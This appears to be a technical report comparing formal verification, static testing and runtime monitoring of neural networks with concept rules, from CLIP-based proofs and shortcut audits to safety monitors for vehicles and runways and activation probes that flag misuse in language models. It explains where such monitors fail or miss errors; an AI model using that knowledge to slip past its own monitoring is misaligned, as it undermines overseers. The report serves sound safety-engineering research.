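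The second box had smaller violations than the first for every rule, and the boxes around groups had even smaller ones. Mangal and colleagues see this as a sign that the network follows the rules better where its labels are right. However, the second box lies inside the first, so its maximum violation cannot be larger. Removing images at random would therefore also tend to shrink the violations.

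A box can contain a counterexample even when every photograph obeys the rule. Suppose, for example, that an embedding has only two numbers, the readings for wheels and ears, and the head predicts "truck" whenever 3 × wheels is greater than ears.

| Photograph | Wheels | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| First truck | 1 | 0 |
| Second truck | 3 | 1 |
| Third truck | 4 | 2 |

The box around all three trucks allows 1 to 4 for wheels and 0 to 2 for ears. It contains the point (1, 2), which combines the first truck's wheels with the third truck's ears. No photograph produced this point, but the head labels it "truck", and the violation is 1. In a smaller box around the second and third trucks, wheels always exceed ears, so the rule holds. It also holds in a box around the first truck alone, but that box covers only one photograph.

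In the study, two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had zero violation for every rule, and each of the three contained only one valid input. Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large networks but that the properties hold only in small regions.

Mangal and colleagues also tried to verify CLIP as a classifier, using boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations either side of the class average. The solver found a counterexample in every case, with violations of around 0.3 in the smallest boxes and about 6 in the largest. The boxes probably contain very few embeddings of real images, although the researchers intended them to contain many. If each of the 512 numbers in an embedding is roughly normally distributed, it lies more than two standard deviations from its average about 4.6% of the time, so the embedding of a typical truck photograph would fall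 outside even the largest box in about 23 of those numbers.

Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to embeddings that don't correspond to meaningful images, though they say some may reveal real faults in the network or the rules. The solver's output isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it is only a list of 512 numbers. Dankworth and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for violations with an attack that changes the pixels of a real photograph, so every violation it finds belongs to an actual image. But the network may still violate a rule even if the attack finds no violation.

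A proof can succeed even for a network that recognises trucks by the road, if CLIP's "wheels" direction also responds to roads. The proof also leaves out the encoder, so it can't detect that the encoder has placed a plane among the ships. Dankworth and colleagues add that the method reads concepts from only one layer, although simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers and fade later.

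A box around known images also doesn't cover all future ones. If the box is built from 2,000 truck photographs, a new truck photograph has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding the previous maximum for a given number. Across 512 numbers, up to a quarter of new truck photographs could fall outside the box for this reason alone.

### Certificates along a path

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) replace the box with a path that starts at a real image. They use CLIP as the classifier and calculate how far one property of an image can change before the label changes.

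For a photograph of gyoza, for example, they write one caption for gyoza and another for triangular gyoza. The embeddings of the two captions span a plane. They split the image's embedding into a part in this plane and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it, then rotate the part in the plane towards the "triangular" caption:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here φ is the angle, r is the length of the part in the plane, and e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the plane. The remainder, which represents everything except the chosen property, stays fixed.

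The similarity to one class caption minus the similarity to another then has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, where A, B and C are constants for that image and pair of classes. The label can change only where such a difference is zero. With A = 3, B = −4 and C = 0, for example, the difference is zero when tan φ = 0.75, at about 37 degrees. Finding the zeros for all pairs of classes divides the path exactly into intervals with a constant label. On a scale from 0 for the original image to 1 for the target caption, the gyoza image kept its label up to 0.77, where the label changed to samosa.

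This certificate also depends on how well captions represent visual properties. To allow for errors, Yang and colleagues can require the label to stay the same for every embedding within a distance δ of the path. An error of size δ can reduce the difference between an embedding's similarities to two class captions, u_c and u_c′, by at most δ‖u_c − u_c′‖. This difference never exceeds ‖u_c − u_c′‖, so the method can't certify anything once δ reaches 1. They define δ as a limit on the distance between any matching image and caption, and a distance of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a single matching pair with a similarity of 0.5 or less would rule out a certificate. They tried a range of values for δ without measuring the true one, and they acknowledge that the bound can be conservative when image and text embeddings lie far apart.

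The paths were checked against generated image sequences in which one property, such as colour or shape, changed gradually. The check compared the share of each path on which the label stayed the same. With captions alone, the average error was between 0 and 9.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and property. An earlier method that draws a straight line between two images had errors of 8.4 to 19.3 points. On real photographs, the caption method's error reached 26.8 points for the viewpoint of aircraft. These photographs are also a less independent check, because CLIP itself ordered them.

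### Groups where the usual correlation breaks

Testing on labelled images can't prove a rule, but it can measure how much a shortcut harms the network's predictions. The tester sorts images by their label and by the suspected spurious feature, then calculates the accuracy for each combination. The lowest result is the worst-group accuracy. Here is an invented example for a classifier that separates ships from other objects:

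| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on water | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Ship on land | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Other object on land | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Other object on water | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 922 | 92.2% |

The overall accuracy of 92.2% hides the fact that the classifier misses 70% of ships on land. The worst-group accuracy of 30% reveals it.

A common benchmark for such tests is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land. In the training set, 3,498 landbirds are on land and 184 on water, while 1,057 waterbirds are on water and only 56 on land. The background alone therefore predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report these results:

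| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on all four groups | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| ResNet50, trained only on the two usual groups | 68.4% | 33.4% |
| The same, trained with swapped backgrounds | 95.1% | 92.2% |
| CLIP, without training on the dataset | 60.0% | 31.5% |
| SAM 3, without training on the dataset | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 86.5% | 70.6% |

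Swapping the backgrounds during training removed most of the errors, which is good evidence that the background caused them. Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the head, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7% when images of the unusual groups were available, so the encoder must have encoded the birds fairly well, and much of the error came from how the head used the embedding. Without those images, the method's worst-group accuracy was only 15.1%.

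CLIP's result matters for concept readers that depend on it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% and an overall accuracy of 75.3% for a different CLIP model. Backgrounds may not explain all of these errors, since CLIP may also be unreliable about which species count as waterbirds. But the results add to the doubt about whether its "wheels" reading is unaffected by the road.

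### Changing one part of an image

Photographs in different groups can differ in more than the background. A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one part of an image and keeping the rest the same.

If a dataset has object masks, as RIVAL10 does, the tester can add random noise only to the object and then only to the background. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of ships in the original photographs, 85% when the ship is noisy and 60% when the sea is noisy. The larger drop with a noisy sea suggests that the classifier relies heavily on the sea, but the two drops are hard to compare because the sea may cover far more pixels than the ship and noisy pictures are unlike anything in the training data.

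Replacing the background is more specific. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small network on 287 roughly marked Waterbirds images to find the bird. A second network fills the hole left by removing the bird, and a program pastes the bird onto another picture's background. They use the resulting images for training, but a tester could use the same method to show a classifier one object on several backgrounds.

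A test that pastes ships onto land needs a control, because pasting can itself confuse the classifier. Suppose the classifier recognises 100 ships in the original photographs, 96 of them when pasted onto a different stretch of sea, and 60 when pasted onto land. Pasting then accounts for about 4 of the 40 errors on land, and the change from sea to land accounts for the other 36.

Image generators can also produce combinations that are rare in photographs. The Spawrious dataset, which Roder and Schweighofer also used, contains generated images of four classes on six kinds of background. However, a generator may make unrequested changes, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated sequences can contain artefacts.

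### Finding shortcuts in text classifiers

All of these tests require someone to suspect a feature first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model suggest the features for text classifiers. Their main test uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK works as follows:

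1. A language model reads a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the second sentence.
2. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, then keeps patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.
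4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the edits.

The classifier counts as exploiting a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. On MNLI, the first step produced 625 candidates, and the second reduced them to ten. The final test confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for its successor RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

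| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
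| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The last pattern has the strongest correlation with its label, but the test didn't confirm that either model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example. Its average drop of 7.4 points is larger than that of the pattern above it, so it presumably failed the test because the drop was not statistically significant. Only about 1% of contradictions contain the pattern, which leaves few examples to edit.

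As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to film reviews, where words such as "stupid" and "superb" correlate strongly with the label for legitimate reasons. The test found no exploited patterns among the 13 it could check on two datasets. The method therefore doesn't treat every correlation as an exploited pattern, though the control used only BERT and one training run.

When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured drops are upper limits for each pattern. The nine confirmed patterns for BERT include three versions of word overlap, so they aren't nine separate shortcuts.

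On a dataset of online comments, UNMASK found ten patterns that BERT used to predict toxicity, six of which contained terms for religion, race or sexual orientation. Retraining the head with groups based on nine of the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used hand-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. But the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot", which are arguably a proper sign of toxicity, so a person still has to review the results. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts that are hard to write as a line of code, such as topic or style.

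### Finding shortcuts in sound recordings

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, planted known shortcuts to see whether an automatic audit would find them. They chose five classes of sound and paired each with another sound that naturally accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one network on recordings of the class with the accompanying sound and another on recordings without it. Each dataset had 500 clips per class, with a tenth reserved for testing.

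Each score in the table is the average of the recall for the class and the recall for everything else, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the same difference for the network trained without the accompanying sound.

| Class and accompanying sound | Tested with the sound | Tested without it | Drop | Drop for the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.075 | −0.098 |
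| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | −0.006 | −0.035 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 0.083 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.268 | 0.000 |

The drop was statistically significant for every pair except dog and clock, so Bolaños and colleagues count four learned shortcuts. They say the comparison isolates the effect of the accompanying sound, but the two test sets contain different recordings of the class. For birds, the network that had not learned from windy recordings also scored 0.083 higher on them, so about half of the drop may come from easier recordings. The evidence is much clearer for liquid, where the other network scored the same on both sets.

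The audit silences short segments of a clip or replaces them with noise, and estimates which segments affect the network's output most, without using the network's internal values. It keeps only the most important tenth of the clip, which six audio-language models then describe. A text model looks for concepts that recur across the descriptions of 30 clips of a class, and the audit reports a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it.

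The audit identified the planted shortcuts for applause, car and liquid as "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking", respectively. For birds, it reported only "continuous sound" instead of wind, so a person would have to listen to the clips to identify the shortcut. One of the six models had recognised the wind, but its answer was dropped because three models had to agree. The audit did not report a clock shortcut for the dog classifier, which had not learned one.

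Bolaños and colleagues say there were no false alarms for networks without a shortcut. However, for the applause network trained without laughter, the audit also reported "beep" and "explosion". They trace the beeps to music that the audit cut off abruptly and the explosions to models misclassifying applause. An engineer who didn't know which shortcut to expect would have to investigate both.

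## Runtime monitoring and static testing compared

A proof, a test and a runtime monitor can all check the same rule, such as predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears. A proof covers a whole region of inputs, such as a box of embeddings, while a test covers a sample and a monitor covers only the current image.

If an engineer has proved that the rule holds throughout a box, a monitor with the same concept reader will never raise an alarm for that rule inside the box. The reverse doesn't hold, because a million images without an alarm don't prove that the next one will satisfy the rule.

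### What a monitor gains and gives up

Proving a rule requires defining the inputs it should cover, and this was the main weakness of the boxes of embeddings that Mangal and colleagues searched. They suggest checking the rule at runtime instead, on the inputs the network actually receives, so that nobody has to define them.

In return, the engineer gives up the assurance that a proof or a test provides in advance, so the first sign of a fault may be an alarm when the vehicle is already in traffic. The monitor also has no correct labels to check against and little time to run. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the network and the monitor together have 33 milliseconds per frame. An alarm helps only if the system can do something safe without the rejected output.

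| | Static verification | Static testing | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs covered | Every input in a defined region | A chosen sample | Each input as it arrives |
| Labels needed | None for the proof | Correct labels for the sample | None in use, but some for setting thresholds |
| Intervening on a concept | A solver can vary the embedding freely | A tester can edit the image and rerun the network | Usually too slow, except for edits to the embedding |
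| New conditions | Not covered outside the region | Not covered until someone collects new images | Covered, if the concept reader still works |
| False alarms | Counterexamples that match no real image | Wrong labels or unnatural edits, which a person can review | Each one interrupts the system |
| Cost per decision in use | None | None | One check per input |
| What a pass proves | The rule holds throughout the region, for that reader | The rule held on the sample at the measured rate | The rule held on this input, whose label may still be wrong |

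### The case for each as the main safeguard

The case for verification is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. If a network passes n independent tests in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million passed tests, while a proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones. But researchers have so far proved concept rules only for small regions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend concentrating proofs on parts with precise specifications, such as the interfaces between components, instead of trying to prove a large model correct.

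Testing is usually better than monitoring for dealing with a shortcut such as the ship classifier's reliance on water. Once a tester has exposed the fault, the developer can retrain the network before anyone depends on it, whereas a monitor leaves the faulty classifier in place and can only reject some of its outputs. Testing also adds no computation when the network runs.

However, testing doesn't stop individual mistakes. ResNet18 mislabels about 3.3% of the RIVAL10 test images, and knowing this figure doesn't help a user who receives a wrong label. Conditions can also change after testing. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes, and of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no class for dogs. A test set collected in summer wouldn't reveal the first problem, while a monitor at least checks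 the new images. Whether a concept monitor detects anything depends on its reader, which may have trouble with the same images.

### Measuring the effect on the whole system

Detection and false-alarm rates describe a monitor, but they don't show how much safer or less useful it makes the system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. They give everything that follows a decision a safety score and a mission score, and compare the average scores with and without the monitor:

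- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with a perfect network minus the score with the monitored one.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

An evaluator can't calculate these scores exactly for a car in traffic and has to approximate them. The simplest approximation treats each image separately and counts every error as equally harmful. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output. Residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. Dividing safety gain by the error rate gives the detection rate, and dividing availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm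 rate.

This simplification can be badly misleading. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while a disturbance such as smoke or sun flare affects the camera image. Their monitor checked image contrast and whether the detected boxes were consistent from frame to frame. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
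|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors per image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor detects about three quarters of the errors on individual images with few false alarms, but over whole runs it prevents only half of the accidents, and 80% of the driving time is lost. Checking every frame can explain much of this loss. If each frame had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the car would stop after about 15 of the 220 frames on average.

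A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another of their experiments, a drone must make an emergency landing, and the monitor checks each candidate landing area for roads and buildings. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute where it is, possibly above a road. Rejecting a good landing area can therefore make the outcome worse than having no monitor, which gives a negative safety gain.

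### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the per-image version of these measures to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, partly because the predicted box had to match the true one closely. They combined three monitors:

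- The operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees.
- The input monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in the image. It rejects the image if any of these values would be extreme for a training image.
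- The internal monitor reads values from the layer just before the output and rejects the detection if they lie outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

Only the operating-domain monitor does something that resembles checking a specification, since it checks rules that people wrote in advance. However, it gets its values from navigation sensors and doesn't examine the image or the network. The input monitor uses named properties, but their limits come from the training data. The internal monitor uses neither named properties nor written rules.

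The written operating domain also requires distinctive runway markings, an unobstructed view of the runway and clear daylight without fog or rain. Dario and colleagues didn't check these conditions because their dataset had no information about them. A concept monitor could fill this gap by checking the image itself for markings or fog.

The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the error rate on the images that the monitors accepted.

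| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Operating domain and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
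| Input and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Combining two monitors reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to about 0.13, and combining all three roughly halved it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

The last column is less encouraging. All three monitors together reject 41% of the images, and the network is still wrong on 17.7% of the rest. Most of the reduction in hazard comes from using the network less often. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would give a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the 0.097 in the table. Only the internal monitor is clearly better than chance, with a gain of 0.040 compared with 0.021 for random rejection at the same rate. This comparison suits the operating-domain monitor less well, because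 it is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach even if the network's output is correct.

The results changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. In the densest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The input monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected almost every correct output, giving an availability cost of 0.666. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor caught only about one in seventeen errors. A concept reader that uses the network's own embedding could fail in the same way.

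### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor's precision depends on how common faults are. If a share π of inputs is faulty, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Hu and colleagues' heatmap monitor flagged 67.8% of images altered by one type of attack and wrongly flagged 20.8% of clean ones. The table shows its precision for different shares of attacked inputs.

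| Inputs attacked | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 77% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked, the monitor detects about 68 of them and raises about 2,059 false alarms. The same monitor would look fairly reliable in a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean images.

In the reported totals, the monitor caught 16.3% of ordinary misclassifications and passed 95.1% of correct cases. If 3.3% of outputs are wrong, 10,000 inputs produce 330 errors. The monitor catches about 54 of them and raises about 474 false alarms, so about 10% of its alarms are correct. The safety gain is 0.005, the residual hazard 0.028 and the availability cost 0.047.

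At the same detection rates, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.7% for the attacks and 0.6% for the misclassifications. Whether a lower precision is acceptable depends on how harmful an undetected error is compared with a needless rejection. The monitor for misclassifications rejects about nine correct outputs for every error it stops, so it is worthwhile only if an undetected error does more harm than nine needless rejections. This is unlikely for a photo archive but quite possible for a pedestrian detector, if the car responds mildly to an alarm.

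### Responding to an alarm

Zheng and colleagues propose using an established design called the Simplex architecture. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks it. When the monitor can no longer confirm that the system is safe, control passes to a simpler controller that engineers have verified to be safe. This second controller might brake, limit the speed or hold a drone in a hover. In a variant called shielding, the capable controller stays in charge, but a shield blocks or changes individual unsafe actions. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

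The fallback must not depend on the output that the monitor rejected. After an alarm about a camera image, a car might use its radar or ask the driver to take over. Ferreira and colleagues point out that if the object belongs to none of the network's classes, the response should not depend on getting a better label for it. A photo archive has an easier task because it can send the image to a person and wait.

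False alarms also limit how the system can respond to an alarm. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.9% means about one false alarm every two seconds, far too many for emergency braking. The engineer could require alarms on three images in a row, which would delay the response by at least 0.2 seconds. This may help less than expected because successive images are similar, so a mistaken concept reading on one is likely to recur on the next.

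### How tests and alarms can support each other

Testing can supply the thresholds that a monitor needs. Suppose a monitor gives each image an alarm score, and the engineer has 1,000 test images that the network handled correctly. Setting the threshold so that ten of these images score above it gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Running the monitor on a separate set of known errors then shows how many it catches at that threshold. Zheng and colleagues stress that such thresholds provide empirical evidence rather than a formal guarantee, and they may well stop working when conditions change.

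Runtime alarms also provide new test cases. An engineer examines each image that raised an alarm to find out whether the network, the concept reader or the rule was at fault. A mislabelled deer on a road goes into the next test set, while a truck with a dog painted on it is a reason to rewrite the rule. The engineer should also examine a random sample of images that raised no alarm, because otherwise the test set will gain only the kinds of errors that the monitor already catches.

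*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a research idea called SemaLens, a set of tools that would use a vision-language model for both runtime monitoring and static testing. Only some of its parts exist.

| Part | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Checks a sequence of images against a temporal rule | Worked example with an experimental NASA rover |
| Analysis and debugging | Reads concepts from a network and locates faults | Studied earlier by Mangal and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues |
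| Test coverage | Measures which concepts a set of test images includes | Proposed |
| Image generation | Creates test images and videos from written requirements | Planned |

The rover example starts with an English requirement that a rover on a designated path must keep moving and reach a traffic cone. A companion tool called REACT uses a language model to produce several more precise readings of the sentence. The engineer selects the intended one, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. The monitor turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as each image arrives. To decide whether the rover is on the path or has reached the cone, the monitor uses CLIP to compare each image with captions and counts a statement as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. In the example sequence, the monitor reports that the requirement holds from the third image onward.

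This shows that the parts fit together, but one short sequence gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The requirement is also difficult to monitor because, as with any "eventually" rule, a monitor can't show that it has been violated until the run ends. Zheng and colleagues note that some properties suitable for verification can't be monitored directly because they depend on future behaviour. A deadline would solve this problem, for example requiring the rover to reach the cone within two minutes.

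Under the proposed coverage measure, an image would cover "traffic cone" or "dusk" if its similarity to the corresponding caption exceeded a threshold. If the rover's monitor raised alarms at dusk, an engineer could check whether the test set contained enough dusk scenes and, if not, generate more. But if the monitor and the coverage measure used the same vision-language model, a mistake such as confusing traffic cones with red bollards would affect both.

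### What a monitor adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built one for a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier is part of a system that asks the driver to take over when the car reaches motorway roadworks.

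The argument divides the main claim, that the classifier meets its safety requirements, into smaller goals about its specification, data, design, measured performance and operation. A monitor mainly supports the operation goal, which requires technical measures to detect and limit weaknesses that remain after deployment. Concepts also help with the earlier goals. For example, "roadwork signs shall be detected" becomes four further requirements on how often the network recognises a sign's white background, red border, triangular shape and construction symbol.

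The classifier is a concept bottleneck model with 43 concepts for 43 kinds of sign. It converts each concept value to yes or no before predicting the label, which prevents leakage through decimal values. Its accuracy averaged 97.34% over 50 training runs, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network. The best bottleneck model missed only one roadwork sign.

The proposed runtime rules limit which concepts can occur together. Every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues give the concept readings for four signs, so readers can check the rules against them.

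| True sign | Predicted sign | Wrong concepts | Runtime rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | All hold |
| Ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | All hold |
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | Two fail |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | All hold |

The rules catch the priority-road error, because the model detected neither a colour nor a shape. They miss the roadwork error, which matters most for this system. The model did not detect the construction symbol, and the concepts it did detect, a white triangle with a red border, are exactly those listed for a yield sign. A stricter monitor that required all the concepts listed for some sign, and no others, would also miss this error. Adding a concept for the triangle's direction could help, because yield signs point down and roadwork signs point up.

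On the full test set, the model predicted 12,288 labels correctly with every concept right and 57 correctly with at least one concept wrong. It got the other 285 labels wrong, all with at least one wrong concept. Comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones would therefore catch every wrong label, but the true concepts aren't known at runtime. The paper doesn't report how many of the 285 errors break the rules. For the goal about operation, the safety case therefore describes a method but provides no measured detection rate, false-alarm rate or tested response.

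Costa de Araujo and colleagues also doubt that the approach will extend easily to pedestrians, whose concepts are much harder to define.

### What standards require

Costa de Araujo and colleagues discuss three standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 requires an argument that the system is functionally safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a defect, when a function isn't good enough for the situation. It requires an argument that wrong outputs from a learned component will not lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO PAS 8800, which was still in preparation when they wrote, adds guidance for AI components and requires sufficient confidence that they meet their safety requirements.

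EASA, the European aviation safety agency, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a learned component should work, such as the environment, location and time of day. According to Dario and colleagues, EASA stresses the need to monitor for inputs unlike the training data and recommends that the training data represent the specified domain. Mavridou and colleagues add that DO-178, the established standard for aircraft software, still applies to the conventional software around a neural network but was not designed for the network itself. The SAE G-34 working group is developing guidance to fill that gap.

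According to these papers, the standards concern what a manufacturer has to demonstrate and do not prescribe concept rules. A manufacturer could use a concept monitor to support an argument under ISO 21448, for example, but would still have to show how often the monitor detects hazardous errors and that the car responds safely to an alarm.

### A missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a concept monitor with static tests on the same faults. Hu and colleagues use heatmaps both to analyse known errors and to check new inputs, but don't examine whether one use finds faults that the other misses. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest applying their rules both in testing and at runtime, but don't measure the results of either.

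Classifiers with planted shortcuts, like those that Adebayo and colleagues trained, would make such a comparison possible. Researchers could give the tester and the monitor the same list of concepts and the same number of labelled images. They could then record which shortcuts the tester finds and how many wrong outputs remain after the developer repairs the network. For the monitor, they would count how many wrong outputs and how many correct ones it rejects on the unrepaired network. The concept list should omit some of the shortcuts, because engineers using either method may fail to name every one in advance.

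## Concept rules on the activations of language models

Most of the monitors described so far check images, but concept rules also work on language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations, which play the same role as ResNet18's embedding. A probe, here any small classifier, uses these activations to detect a concept such as "threat". A rule then combines the probes' outputs for several concepts to determine whether to raise an alarm.

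### One rule, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to catch extortion with the rule

threat ∧ payment ⇒ flag.

The probes return a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the monitor counts a concept as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. As the model writes a message, the highest readings in each part might be:

| Part of the message | Threat | Payment | Present so far |
|---|---|---|---|
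| "There is a problem with your tax return." | 0.08 | 0.20 | Neither |
| "Officers will arrest you tonight" | 0.93 | 0.04 | Threat |
| "unless you pay with gift cards." | 0.35 | 0.91 | Threat and payment |

No single part has both concepts above 0.5, so a rule that checked one token at a time would miss the extortion. The monitor therefore tracks which concepts have appeared in the last N tokens and raises the alarm during the third part.

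If N covers the whole conversation, a user who asks for a summary of a crime novel and later asks how to pay a bill by bank transfer can trigger the rule. A short window avoids this but misses a scam that unfolds slowly. The record also ignores order, so it can't express "a threat followed by a demand for payment". Temporal logic can, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, which applies temporal logic rules to conversations. But TemporalGuard derives its basic statements from the messages, not from activations.

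### The GAVEL rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) reads 23 concepts from a model's activations, including "threat" and "payment tools". Its nine rules don't include the extortion rule above. The closest is a rule for tax scams, which requires a threat and the topic of taxation.

GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each concept to train the reader. The monitored model then received each text with an instruction such as "think about making threats while revising the following", and its activations were recorded as it wrote the revision. The reader, a small recurrent network that processes five tokens at a time and carries information forward, learned from these activations to return one probability per concept. Although each training text illustrated a single concept, the network often detected several on the same token in the test conversations.

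The rules flagged 1.0% of ordinary conversations when the reader used the outputs of the attention mechanism, through which a token takes in information from other tokens. They flagged 20.4% when it used the layers' hidden states.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested each rule on 100 conversations that showed the misuse and 500 harmless ones on a related subject. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. A "directive" is an instruction to the user, such as to click, buy or send something.

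| Misuse | Concepts the rule requires | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Writing content, and a directive to click or provide something, or personal information | 95% | 0% |
| SQL injection | Writing a database query, and incorrect query syntax | 89% | 0% |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial claims, and emotional engagement, posing as human or flattery | 90% | 1% |
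| Anti-LGBTQ content | Writing content, LGBTQ+ topic, and threats or hate speech | 100% | 0% |
| Election propaganda | Writing content, and electoral politics | 99% | 1% |
| Racism | Writing content, ethnic or racial identity, and threats or hate speech | 99% | 2% |
| Tax scam | Threat, and taxation | 86% | 0% |
| Romance scam | Emotional engagement, a directive or payment tools, and building trust or posing as human | 100% | 1% |
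| E-commerce scam | Personal information, payment tools, and a directive | 90% | 4% |

The false-alarm rates vary between experiments. For the e-commerce rule, Rozenfeld and colleagues report 0% in their main comparison, 4% in this experiment and 14% in the test of different activations.

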